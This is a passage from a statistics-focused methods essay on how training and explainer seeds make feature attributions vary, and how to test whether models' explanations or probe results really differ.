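Showing that agreement is better than chance doesn't help much either. Two top-five lists drawn at random from 47 features would have an average Jaccard index of about 0.06, and even the unstable neural network's index is well above that. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) makes a similar comparison for gene rankings. With ordinary integrated gradients, a typical gene's percentile rank had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across training seeds, compared with 0.278 for unrelated rankings. The rankings are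 clearly reproducible in part, but a typical gene still moves by about ten percentile points from seed to seed.

Müller and colleagues found that whether Euclidean distance or top-feature disagreement made the models look more diverse depended on the dataset and the attribution method. Researchers should therefore choose the distance that suits their claim. If the claim is about which features drive a decision, a top-$k$ measure fits best, and the researcher should choose $k$ before seeing the results.

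### The dual-seed protocol

Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurements of SHAP's noise floor. They used two small tabular datasets, Diabetes (392 patients) and German Credit (988 applicants), and two large ones, Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers) and ACS Income (45,960 people). They trained five kinds of model on each, ranging from decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data.

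Their dual-seed protocol explains every test case in two sets of five runs. In one set the model seed changes and the explainer's settings stay fixed. In the other the trained model stays fixed and the explainer seed changes, so that SHAP draws a different 100 background rows each time. They chose 100 because SHAP's own tutorials commonly use that number. Five runs make ten pairs, so each case yields ten distances per source. (The pairs share runs, so these are not ten independent observations.)

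On the small datasets, changing the model seed generally changed the explanations more than changing the explainer seed did, though not for every kind of model. The reverse was true on the large datasets. Model seeds may matter more on small datasets because a few hundred examples constrain training less, so different runs can reach different solutions. If the pattern holds elsewhere, researchers with plenty of data can lower their noise floor considerably by averaging explainer runs, but those with little data will need to retrain their models.

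To judge whether a distance is large, Hwang and colleagues compare it with two random reference models. For Euclidean distance they use a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random among the features. Let $T$ be the total, $g$ the number of leading features, $s$ the share they receive on average, and $\kappa$ a number that is higher when the random divisions vary less. The typical distance between two random divisions is

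$$\sqrt{\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1 - \frac{s^2}{g} - \frac{(1-s)^2}{d-g}\right)}$$

The central values are $T = 0.4$, $s = 0.7$ and $\kappa = 10$, and a third of the features (rounded down) count as leading. For the five-feature loan example, these values give 0.12, and the lowest result across the settings tested is 0.084. The observed distance of 0.042 is half that lowest result, so the two runs agree by this standard, even though the top feature changed.

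For rankings they use a Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking $\pi_0$ and perturbs it:

$$P(\pi) \propto q^{\,\text{number of feature pairs in a different order from } \pi_0}$$

At their central value of $q = 0.4$, each additional reversed pair makes a ranking 2.5 times less likely. They draw two rankings around the same centre, measure the distance between them, and average that distance over 20,000 repetitions. The threshold for each measure is the lowest average over the settings they try.

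With the model fixed and 100 background rows, the share of Euclidean distances above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. For the top-three sets, however, the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows had a share above the threshold of 24% on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated, because the two thresholds are not equally strict. Replacing one member of a top-three set gives a Jaccard distance (1 minus the index) of 0.5. The threshold on German Credit was 0.298, so any change in the top three exceeded it. To reach its threshold, a Euclidean distance had to be as large as the distance between two random divisions of the credit. Hwang and colleagues also set $q$ to roughly match the variability they observed, so the Mallows model isn't an independent standard for how much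 variability is too much. They present the thresholds as descriptive benchmarks, not significance tests.

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, two explanations of the same prediction by the same FT-Transformer had different top-ranked features 42.9% of the time. On German Credit and Diabetes, this happened only 4.4% and 5.9% of the time, so most of the instability there was among lower-ranked features. Explanations of confident predictions weren't reliably more stable. For some kinds of model on Give Me Some Credit, explanations were less stable for near-certain predictions than for borderline ones, perhaps because all the attributions were small and close together.

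Alice, the applicant whose two explanations had no top feature in common, is an extreme case. Over five runs, none of her features made the top three more than three times. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs. One pair of explanations is therefore weak evidence of the typical noise floor, and researchers should report the distribution over many inputs.

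Attributions vary less when more background rows are used. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of changed top-three sets from 49% to 19%. A method that selects representative background rows was less effective at 100 rows, with the leading feature still differing in 32.0% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues also tested conditional Shapley values on the Diabetes dataset. These varied between runs too, but somewhat less than ordinary Shapley values.

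#### What the protocol cannot separate

SHAP samples both background rows and subsets of features, but the explainer seed reliably controls only the sampling of background rows. The study allowed Kernel SHAP up to 1,024 subsets, enough to cover every subset of ten or fewer features without sampling. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 possible subsets. When Hwang and colleagues used all the training data as background, the variation on Diabetes disappeared, but on German Credit the two neural models' top-three sets still changed in about 9% to 13% of pairs, presumably because subsets were still being sampled. This sampling may also inflate the German Credit figures for the model seed, because it was also uncontrolled when the model seed varied.

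The protocol also varies each seed while holding the other at one value, whereas a full design would cross every model seed with every explainer seed. Müller and colleagues found that some trained models need more samples than others, so the explainer noise measured on one model may not apply to another. The model seed controls model selection as well as training. If two seeds led to different hyperparameters, the two models would not strictly share a recipe, and the measured training noise would be too high to use in a claim about a fixed recipe.

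### How the task changes the noise floor

Researchers had already noticed the effect of retraining. Watson and colleagues measured it in 2021 by training a simple classifier to guess which of two models an explanation came from. If its accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the explanations is

$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

which is 1 when the classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right. For SHAP, consistency averaged about 33% for retrained chest X-ray networks, against 94% for support vector machines, an older type of model whose training has a single best solution. The second figure comes from handwritten digits, not X-rays. On the same digits, single neural networks scored between 0% and 7%, so the like-for-like gap is even wider. However, this measure captures how detectable a difference is and not how large it is. A classifier that sees hundreds of pixel scores can learn to recognise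 a tiny but systematic shift, and consistency would then be near zero for two maps that look alike to a person.

Loncour and colleagues studied what affects the noise floor. They used the same design as the French study, with 200 fine-tuned models per dataset (RoBERTa for English, CamemBERT for French) and a subset with statistically similar accuracy (100 models in the word-order experiment). They then explained only texts to which all of these models gave the same label, so that all explanations of a text were for the same answer. This excluded the texts on which the models disagreed, so the noise floor over all texts is probably higher.

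Their stability measure takes each model's explanation in turn and correlates it with the average of all the others. With $m$ models, whose explanations of one text are the vectors $e_1, \dots, e_m$, it is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{corr}\!\left(e_i,\ \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e_j\right)$$

In the first test, shuffling the words of the "John" and "James" sentences made their almost identical explanations slightly less stable. The drop in stability was significant for 79 of the 80 texts, although every model still classified the test set perfectly.

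The class mattered more. Loncour and colleagues replaced "James" with a random word, so that one class contained "John" and the other could be recognised only by the absence of that name. Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, can only score words that are present, so it had nothing obvious to highlight in the second class, and stability there fell to about 0.7. The noise floor can therefore be higher for one class than for the other, even with the same recipe and the same 200 models.

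The largest difference was between tasks. Explanations were more stable for models that sorted scientific abstracts into astrophysics and number theory than for models that sorted French articles into news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest the cause is the two scientific fields' more distinctive vocabularies. But the abstracts were also less than half as long and in a different language, and the models started from a different pre-trained network, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible. A researcher therefore can't assume that the noise floor from one task applies to another.

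A stability of 0.7 also overstates how closely two individual models agree. Averaging 99 explanations removes most of their individual noise, so each explanation correlates better with the average than with any other single explanation. If all pairs correlate equally, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.49 between two models' explanations, which is the figure researchers need when they compare one model with another.

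### Opposite maps from the same recipe

Besides shifting scores, the noise can invert a map. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each one as a token. Patch decoding, a popular way to explain these models, applies the model's final classification step to each patch's internal vector and maps the scores for the correct class. It isn't strictly attribution, because a patch's score doesn't measure how much the patch contributed to the prediction, but people read its maps much as they read attribution maps.

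Schaffer and colleagues trained small 12-layer models on synthetic images, each with an 8-by-8-pixel object in a 20-by-20 field of noise, using three seeds for every configuration. Some models were classifiers, and others learned to match images with paired vectors, much as CLIP-style models match images with captions. They call an attribution map aligned if patches on the object score higher than the background, and inverted if the background scores higher. In one configuration of the matching models, one seed gave mostly aligned maps, one gave mostly inverted maps and one gave no clear pattern. Models that learned the same task performed about equally well.

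An average over such seeds would describe none of the models, just as it would for the 1-back heads that formed in layer 3 or layer 4. The researcher therefore has to look at the individual runs.

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that the flip can occur without any difference in behaviour. In a toy transformer, a number $\alpha$ sets the scale and sign of what the attention layer passes on. If the other weights are chosen suitably, the model gives exactly the same outputs for every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \le -1$, but its maps are aligned on average when $\alpha > 0$ and inverted when $\alpha \le -1$.

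Two models with identical outputs on every possible input get identical scores from exact Shapley values or integrated gradients, provided the baseline is the same, because both methods depend only on how the output responds to the input. Methods that read or pass values through a network's internal layers, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, don't guarantee this. That is one reason to hesitate before concluding that the French news classifiers from seeds 1 and 3 really weigh words differently.

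The flips may be less common in full-sized models. Schaffer and colleagues also examined 29 published CLIP-style checkpoints that differed in size, data and length of training. All 29 were strongly inverted, with aligned maps for only 2% to 14% of images. They were not seeds of one recipe, but since these larger changes left the pattern intact, a new seed alone would probably not reverse it. Classifiers varied more. DeiT-S and the larger DeiT-B, which belong to the same family, had aligned maps for 1.4% and 92.2% of images respectively. With only one checkpoint of each, there is no noise floor for judging whether this gap means that the two models represent objects differently.

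### When explanations hold across seeds

Retraining doesn't always change the explanation. In *Explainability From Training With Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on immune cells, will bind to a fragment of a virus or other target. They recorded attributions throughout training, grouped input positions whose importance rose and fell together, and labelled each group by its role in the known three-dimensional structures. They trained every model with three seeds and compared explanations across seeds for two models, a convolutional network and a transformer. Each model's explanations were similar across seeds. The convolutional network's explanations, for example, consistently emphasized how the fragment sits in the molecule that presents it to the immune cell.

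The evidence is limited, because Li and colleagues show the similarity in figures and don't give a distance. Their explanations are also coarse, with many positions sharing one label, so individual attributions could change without changing the overall picture. That may be a good reason to use coarse explanations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) likewise reports that correlations between models' attributions to image regions were stable across training seeds, even though individual maps can vary. Researchers who only make claims about regions or groups of features may have to account for much less variation between training runs than those who make claims about single pixels or words.

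Li and colleagues could, however, get different explanations of the same trained model by changing the attribution method. In their main comparison, they used one method for the convolutional network and others for the transformers, choosing methods to suit each architecture. They conclude that the convolutional network relies more on the target fragment and the transformers more on the receptor. Using three seeds makes it less likely that this difference is an accident of training, but it could still come from the methods rather than the models.

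## Testing whether two models' attributions differ

If a training recipe affects the explanations, they should differ more between runs of different recipes than between runs of the same recipe. Chance can also produce such a gap, especially with few runs, so the researcher needs to know how often randomly regrouping the same runs would produce a gap as large.

### The seed-label permutation test

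1. Train several runs of each recipe, each with its own seed.
2. Explain the same inputs with every run, using the same method, baseline and number of samples.
3. For each pair of runs, measure the distance between their explanations of each input and average over the inputs.
4. Take the mean distance between runs of different recipes and subtract the mean distance between runs of the same recipe.
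5. Reassign the runs to the two recipes in every other possible way, keeping the group sizes, and repeat step 4 each time.
6. Count how many assignments, including the real one, give a result at least as large as the real one.

In symbols,

$$T = \bar d_{\text{between}} - \bar d_{\text{within}}, \qquad p = \frac{\text{number of assignments with } T \ge T_{\text{real}}}{\text{number of assignments}}$$

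Suppose a researcher trains three runs of each recipe and gets these distances (all invented):

| | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| **A2** | | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| **A3** | | | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| **B1** | | | | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| **B2** | | | | | 0.38 |

The nine distances between recipes average 0.47 and the six within recipes average 0.35, so $T = 0.12$. Swapping A3 and B2 changes the averages to 0.427 and 0.415, which lowers $T$ to 0.01. The other reassignments give values of $T$ from −0.03 to 0.01. The real assignment therefore has the largest $T$, but the p-value is still 0.10.

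Three runs per recipe can't do better than that. There are 20 ways to choose which three runs to call A, but calling the same two groups B and A instead leaves every distance where it was, so only ten assignments are distinct. With $n$ runs of each recipe, the smallest attainable p-value is $2/\binom{2n}{n}$:

| Runs per recipe | Distinct assignments | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1/10 = 0.100 |
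| 4 | 35 | 1/35 = 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 1/126 = 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 1/462 = 0.002 |

Groups of different sizes have no such mirror images, so three runs of one recipe and four of the other also give 35 distinct assignments. Ten runs of each give 92,378, so it's easier to draw a random sample of them and use the add-one formula given earlier.

For a claim about two particular networks, the same procedure works with repeated explainer runs in place of training runs.

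### Unequal spread

The test can reject even when the two recipes have the same average explanation, because equal averages alone don't make the labels exchangeable and $T$ also responds to differences in spread.

Suppose every run of recipe A gives the same explanation, and each run of recipe B gives one at a distance of 1 from it, in a random direction. With many features, random deviations are nearly at right angles to each other, so two runs of B are about $\sqrt{2} = 1.41$ apart. The mean distance between recipes is 1, the mean within them is (0 + 1.41)/2 = 0.71, and $T$ is the difference, 0.29. With five runs of each recipe, every other way of dividing the ten runs into two groups of five gives a lower $T$. The p-value would therefore be the smallest possible, 1/126, even though the two recipes give the same explanation when averaged over many runs.

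The recipes differ here only in how consistent they are, so it would be wrong to report that they rely on different features. Researchers should therefore give the within-recipe distance for each recipe separately and also compare the average explanations.

Spread and average often change together. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of a language model 16 times each on identical responses with identical random rewards. With one set of responses, the later checkpoint's arithmetic accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one's by 2.9. The later checkpoint's results also varied much more from run to run. If a test responds to both differences, a researcher can't tell from the test which one caused the rejection.

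When the claim concerns the average of a single number, such as the share of attribution on punctuation, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume equal spread. It divides the difference in averages by its estimated standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_A - \bar x_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance between runs of a recipe and $n$ is the number of runs.

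### Why thousands of inputs don't replace seeds

With three runs per recipe and 5,000 inputs, shuffling the recipe labels separately for each input tests whether these six networks would still differ on new inputs. They probably would, even if all six had the same recipe. Because this shuffling allows a huge number of assignments, the p-value can be tiny without being evidence that the recipes differ.

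Sellam and colleagues compared gender bias in two of their 25 BERT models, which differed only in their pre-training seed. They trained 25 classifiers on each model for coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias by correlating how a classifier treated occupations with the real share of women in them. The average bias was 0.37 for one seed and 0.57 for the other (p = 0.009). This is good evidence that the two checkpoints differ, but the training recipe can't explain the difference, because both models used the same one.

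Averaging over a few seeds before testing doesn't remove the problem. In *InPars-Light*, Boytsov, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained search-ranking models with three seeds each, averaged each query's score over the seeds, and ran a paired test across queries. On a collection of about 3,400 queries, pre-training their largest model on queries from all collections seemed to reduce its score from 0.462 to 0.327, a significant drop. They later found that one of the three seeds had failed to converge. The best seeds of the two versions scored 0.492 and 0.475, a gap about an eighth as large. Averaging discards the variation between seeds, so the test can't account for one bad run.

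### Resampling seeds and inputs together

The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues introduced alongside their models, accounts for uncertainty from both seeds and test examples. It starts from a table with one row per test example and one column per seed. The researcher draws as many rows as the table has, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then does the same for the columns. The average over the resampled table is one bootstrap estimate. The spread of 1,000 such estimates shows roughly how far the original average might be from the value that unlimited seeds and examples would give.

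To compare two recipes, the researcher resamples both and records the difference each time. The one-sided p-value is the share of resamples in which the difference is opposite to the predicted direction. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias with extra text with swapped pronouns. They continued training existing models on this text, and they trained new models on it from scratch. With 25 seeds of each and 60 occupations as test examples, the average bias was 0.256 for continued training and 0.192 for training from scratch.

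| What they resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who treated the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest would have reported a clear improvement. The comparison needs enough seeds and enough inputs, because adding more of one doesn't make up for having too few of the other.

#### When seeds can be paired

Continued training produces the kind of pairs described earlier, with one checkpoint from before the modification and one from after. In a paired Multi-Bootstrap, the researcher draws one list of seeds and uses it for both recipes. In an unpaired one, the researcher draws a separate list for each recipe but uses the same examples for both. If $n$ pairs of runs correlate at $r$ and each recipe's runs have variance $\sigma^2$, the seeds contribute a variance of $2\sigma^2(1-r)/n$ to the difference, so a correlation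 of 0.75 reduces this variance to a quarter of what it would be for uncorrelated runs. Bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 in the original BERT models and from 0 to 0.4 in the modified ones. Although these ranges overlap, the average reduction was 0.162, with a p-value of 0.001 in the paired test.

Two runs form a pair only if they share some of the randomness that affects their results. Mao and colleagues paired their two checkpoints' runs by using the same responses, the same random rewards and the same starting values for the weights they trained. Using the same seed for two different architectures usually doesn't pair their runs, because it produces unrelated starting weights.

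A permutation test for paired runs swaps the recipe labels only within pairs, so $n$ pairs have $2^n$ possible assignments and the smallest two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$. With five pairs, that minimum is 0.0625. A test at the 0.05 level therefore needs at least six pairs, even though pairing removes noise.

#### Limits of the bootstrap

A bootstrap treats the observed seeds as representative of all possible seeds, but five seeds are too few to represent them well. Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one reinforcement-learning algorithm, repeatedly split a random selection into two equal groups, and tested whether the groups differed. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, any difference a test found was a false positive. With five runs per group, an ordinary bootstrap test at the 5% level had a false positive rate of about 10%, while the rate for Welch's test was closer to 5%.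 They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

Sellam and colleagues used the Multi-Bootstrap on five pairs of runs to test whether pre-training for twice as long helps. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.837 to 0.844, with a p-value below 0.001. A permutation test that swaps labels within five pairs can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/32, or about 0.03. The improvement may well be real, but the lower p-value depends on the bootstrap's assumption about the seeds.

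Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for quantities that average a score over examples, such as accuracy or the share of attribution on punctuation. But the mean distance within a recipe depends on pairs of runs, and when a resample contains the same run twice, the distance between the copies is zero. With five seeds, a fifth of the pairs on average are copies of the same run, which lowers the within-recipe distance and inflates $T$. The permutation test is therefore safer for distances.

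### How many seeds to train

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, starting with five seeds of each. The average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that if the true difference were as large as the observed one, a one-sided test with five seeds would miss it 51% of the time. Ten seeds would reduce that to 19%. They then ran ten seeds of each and got a p-value of 0.0037.

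With five seeds, a test can also give a significant result when there is no real difference. In another comparison, five runs of an algorithm labelled "Algo1" beat five runs of the same algorithm labelled "Algo2", with a p-value of 0.031.

The invented punctuation example had an average difference of 6 points and a standard deviation of 6.3 points in each recipe. If those were the true values, a two-sided test with five runs per recipe would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 19 runs per recipe. Low power also makes significant results exaggerate the true difference. With five runs per recipe and this spread, a difference must be at least 9.2 points to be significant, so every significant result would be too large by at least half.

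These calculations need an estimate of the spread, which often comes from a small pilot and can be far too low. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a researcher needs 17 seeds per algorithm to detect a difference of 0.9 standard deviations 80% of the time. A pilot with five seeds can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and the researcher would then calculate that seven seeds are enough. Colas and colleagues suggest at least 20 runs in the pilot, and then more runs in the main study than the calculated number.

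That advice is unrealistic for large models, since the pilot would cost more than most studies. A cheaper option is to use runs from a public suite of seeds with a similar recipe and task, though the spread may not carry over. The researcher can also use such a suite to check the test itself, by randomly splitting runs of one recipe into two groups many times and counting how often the test rejects. At the 5% level, it should reject about 5% of the time.

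### Finding out which features differ

The permutation test on distances gives a single p-value for the whole explanation. A researcher who wants to say which features differ needs one test per feature, and therefore a correction for multiple comparisons.

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, treat the explanation of a single prediction this way. They replace a feature with plausible alternatives, test whether the model's original output is surprising by comparison, and correct the resulting p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

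$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and reports the first $k$ features. It keeps the expected share of false positives among the reported features at or below $\alpha$. The same correction works when each p-value comes from a comparison between recipes.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. Attributions may not meet this condition, because SHAP scores for a prediction add up to a fixed total, so when one feature's score rises, others must fall. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence, as Burns and colleagues note. It divides $\alpha$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 3.6 for 20 features.

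Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of seeds a study needs. With five runs per recipe, no permutation p-value can fall below 1/126, or 0.0079. The Bonferroni threshold for 20 features is 0.0025, so no feature can pass, however large its difference. Benjamini–Hochberg can find a difference only if at least four features reach the minimum p-value, and Benjamini–Yekutieli only if twelve do. Six runs per recipe lower the minimum to 0.0022, which is below the Bonferroni threshold.

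Researchers who can't add more runs can use the permutations to correct for testing many features. For every reassignment of the runs, they compute the standardised difference for each feature and record only the largest. A feature's corrected p-value is the share of assignments whose largest difference is at least as big as the one observed for that feature. This limits the chance of even one false positive and accounts for correlations between features. The threshold needs no further division, so with five runs per recipe, a very clear difference in one feature can have a corrected p-value as low as 1/126.

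A researcher can also test groups of features before individual ones. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) arranges features in a hierarchy and shuffles all the features in a group together. If a group shows no significant effect, the procedure skips everything below it. Applied to two recipes, the researcher might first compare the total attribution on punctuation, then test commas and quotation marks separately only if the totals differ. This reduces the number of tests, but it can miss differences that cancel out in the total, such as more attribution on commas and less on quotation marks.

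### Showing that two recipes agree

A non-significant result can mean that the recipes agree or that the study was too small. To claim sameness, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which makes a meaningful difference the null hypothesis. For a difference $\delta$ between averages and a margin $m$ chosen in advance, the researcher runs two one-sided tests:

$$H_1: \delta \le -m \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_2: \delta \ge m$$

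If both one-sided tests reject at the 5% level, we can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference falls inside the margin.

Choosing the margin means judging how large a difference would matter, and the noise floor is a natural scale for it. In the first example, runs of the same recipe were 0.35 apart. A researcher might decide that two recipes are equivalent if changing the recipe adds less than a tenth of that, or 0.035, to the distance. Only the upper limit matters here, since the concern is that the recipes are too far apart. The permutation test can't provide that limit, because it only tests the hypothesis that the labels are arbitrary.

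Showing equivalence usually takes more runs than showing a difference. If the punctuation recipes had exactly the same average, it would take nearly 30 runs of each to have an 80% chance of showing that their averages are within 5 points of each other.

### Does the class of model determine the explanation?

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) makes the unusually broad claim that the class of model is the cause when accurate models give the same predictions but different explanations. Thackshanaramana B trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and one linear model (logistic regression) on each of 24 tabular datasets, with default settings and three seeds. The study then compared the models' SHAP rankings on the test cases where all five made the same prediction.

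Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. Three fifths of the comparisons were between two tree models, so the 35.4% does not estimate disagreement between model classes.

#### How many independent comparisons there are

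The study's 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two averages, 0.257 to 0.265, is far too narrow because it treats all 93,510 comparisons as independent. The comparisons come from 9,351 explained cases, and the cases come from only 360 trained models. Each case compares five models in ten pairs, so every model appears in four of them. Another analysis lets average agreement vary by dataset, but it still assumes that the gap is the same in every dataset and that comparisons within a dataset are independent.

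Datasets are a more defensible unit of analysis. The gap was significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. Those individual tests have the same flaw, but a sign test uses only the direction of the gap. If the direction is the same in 23 datasets, the p-value is about 0.000003, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

The main experiment has only one linear model, so it is less clear whether the gap is between classes of model. With five algorithms, the "linear" label can be assigned in only five ways, so a permutation test on the class labels can't give a p-value below 1/5. Adding datasets makes it more certain that logistic regression differs from the other four algorithms, but doesn't show that linear models in general do. An appendix helps by adding more linear models, whose attributions correlated at 0.76 to 0.83 with each other and 0.39 to 0.47 with those of the trees. But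 these linear models are closely related, and three of them are the same algorithm at different settings.

The study also used a different explainer for each class, TreeSHAP for the trees and the sampling-based KernelSHAP for logistic regression. Repeated runs showed that KernelSHAP's sampling noise was small, but the explainers could still differ systematically, for instance in how they fill in absent features. When Thackshanaramana B repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME for every model, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The paper attributes this to LIME's use of local linear approximations, which could make any two models look more alike. The switch to a single explainer is an equally plausible cause, and running KernelSHAP on all five models would help to decide between the two.

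#### The control with perfect agreement

The paper's central evidence is a control experiment on 20 datasets, with the same training and test data for every model. XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000 with no variation. XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369, and the paper concludes that "Training variance explains nothing".

Perfect agreement should have been a warning, because XGBoost's default settings use every row and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed does not change the model. The control also fixed the data, which removed the other source of variation. If it kept those defaults, each comparison within the class was between a model and an exact copy of it, with none of the training variation that a noise floor is supposed to measure.

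This also inflates the effect size, which the paper reports as 2.78 standard deviations. The mixed pairs have a standard deviation of 0.321, but combining it with the copies' standard deviation of 0 lowers it to 0.227, and dividing the gap of 0.631 by 0.227 gives 2.78. A useful control would be to retrain each algorithm on resampled training data and explain the same test cases each time.

A smaller experiment with neural networks has a more realistic noise floor:

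| Pair | Mean rank correlation | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

A neural network's explanation was almost as similar to a tree model's as to another neural network's, but noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference between neural and tree models. If they had the same underlying explanation and differed only by noise, their expected correlation would be about $\sqrt{0.552 \times 0.717} = 0.63$, but the observed value was 0.51. (This calculation is rough because the figures are averages over many cases and the tree pairs mix two algorithms.) For linear and tree models, the same calculation gives 0.77 against an observed 0.525, a larger gap. Thackshanaramana B accepts that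 the variation among neural networks is a real limitation of the theory.

#### The theorem

The paper also offers a proof that the gap between classes persists however much data there is. The theorem assumes that the true relationship contains at least one interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Unlike linear models, trees can represent interactions. The paper says that virtually every real dataset with correlated features meets this assumption, but features can be correlated without interacting in their effects.

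A more serious problem is that the proof's argument for why two tree models' explanations converge doesn't depend on the models being trees. It relies only on the claims that models with the same predictions compute nearly the same function and that SHAP values depend only on that function. The same argument would imply that the explanations of a tree model and a linear model also converge if the two models always agree, which contradicts the theorem.

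There is no contradiction if SHAP explains the models' scores and the models agree only on their yes-or-no labels. A tree model and a linear model can give every applicant the same label while assigning different probabilities. But two tree models can do the same, so agreement on labels no longer guarantees that their explanations converge. The proof then needs the further assumption that training leads all tree models to the same scores.

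Two other steps fail as stated. The proof treats a change in the sign of a feature's attribution as a change in the ranking, but scores of 5, 0.1 and −3 keep their order if the 0.1 becomes −0.1. According to the theorem, the gap vanishes if there are no interactions. But an outcome that depends on $x_1^2 + x_2$ involves no interactions, and a tree can still follow the curve in $x_1$ while a linear model can't.

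Tree and linear models will still compute different functions as data grows if the tree models approach the true scores and no linear model can match those scores. Their SHAP values can then stay different too. The experiments still show that, with default settings and these explainers, logistic regression ranks features differently from four tree-based models on nearly all of the 24 datasets. They don't establish how much of that gap comes from the class of model and how much from retraining or the change of explainer.

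## Comparing what probes find in two models

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Its accuracy depends not only on the model but also on the type of probe, its training data and the layer it reads, and settings that look identical for both models can favour one of them. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 92% accuracy from model A and 85% from model B, the difference does not by itself show that A represents grammar better.

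### How the probe affects the score

Some models have longer activation vectors than others. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes on seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. The vectors ranged in length from 768 to 4,096 numbers. A linear probe has one weight per number, so probes on longer vectors are more flexible. A linear probe with an intercept on $d$ numbers can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ training examples, barring coincidences in where the examples lie. With 2,000 examples, a probe on the longest vectors could fit even random labels perfectly, while a probe on the shortest almost never could.

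Flexibility can also lower the score on new examples. Take ordinary linear regression with $n$ training examples, $d$ normally distributed inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the labels. Errors in the fitted weights add, on average,

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

to the squared error of a prediction. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan had 6,049 essays and trained on 80% of them, or about 4,840. For the three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding they compared, the formula gives:

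| Model | Width | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1,024 | $0.27\sigma^2$ |
| 4 billion | 2,560 | $1.1\sigma^2$ |
| 8 billion | 4,096 | $5.5\sigma^2$ |

Averaged over all layers and probe types, the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 8-billion one. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan traced this to the linear regression probe, which did unusually badly on the larger model. Without that probe, the larger model was ahead by 0.002. A lightly regularised regression with almost as many weights as training examples would do badly whatever the model represents, so the ranking may have depended on the number of dimensions in each model's activations. Their non-linear probes also grew with the model, because each had a hidden layer as wide as the activations. These probes had about 0.6 million weights for the narrowest model and 17 million for the widest.

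Reducing both models' activations to the same number of dimensions may discard more of the relevant information from one model than from the other. It's safer to repeat the comparison with several probe sizes and see whether the ranking holds.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights to prevent overfitting, causes a similar problem. The usual penalty is $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. If model A's activations are ten times larger than model B's, A's probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, so its penalty is a hundred times smaller. The same $\lambda$ therefore restrains A's probe much less. The remedy is to put the activations on a common scale and choose $\lambda$ separately for each model, using only training data.

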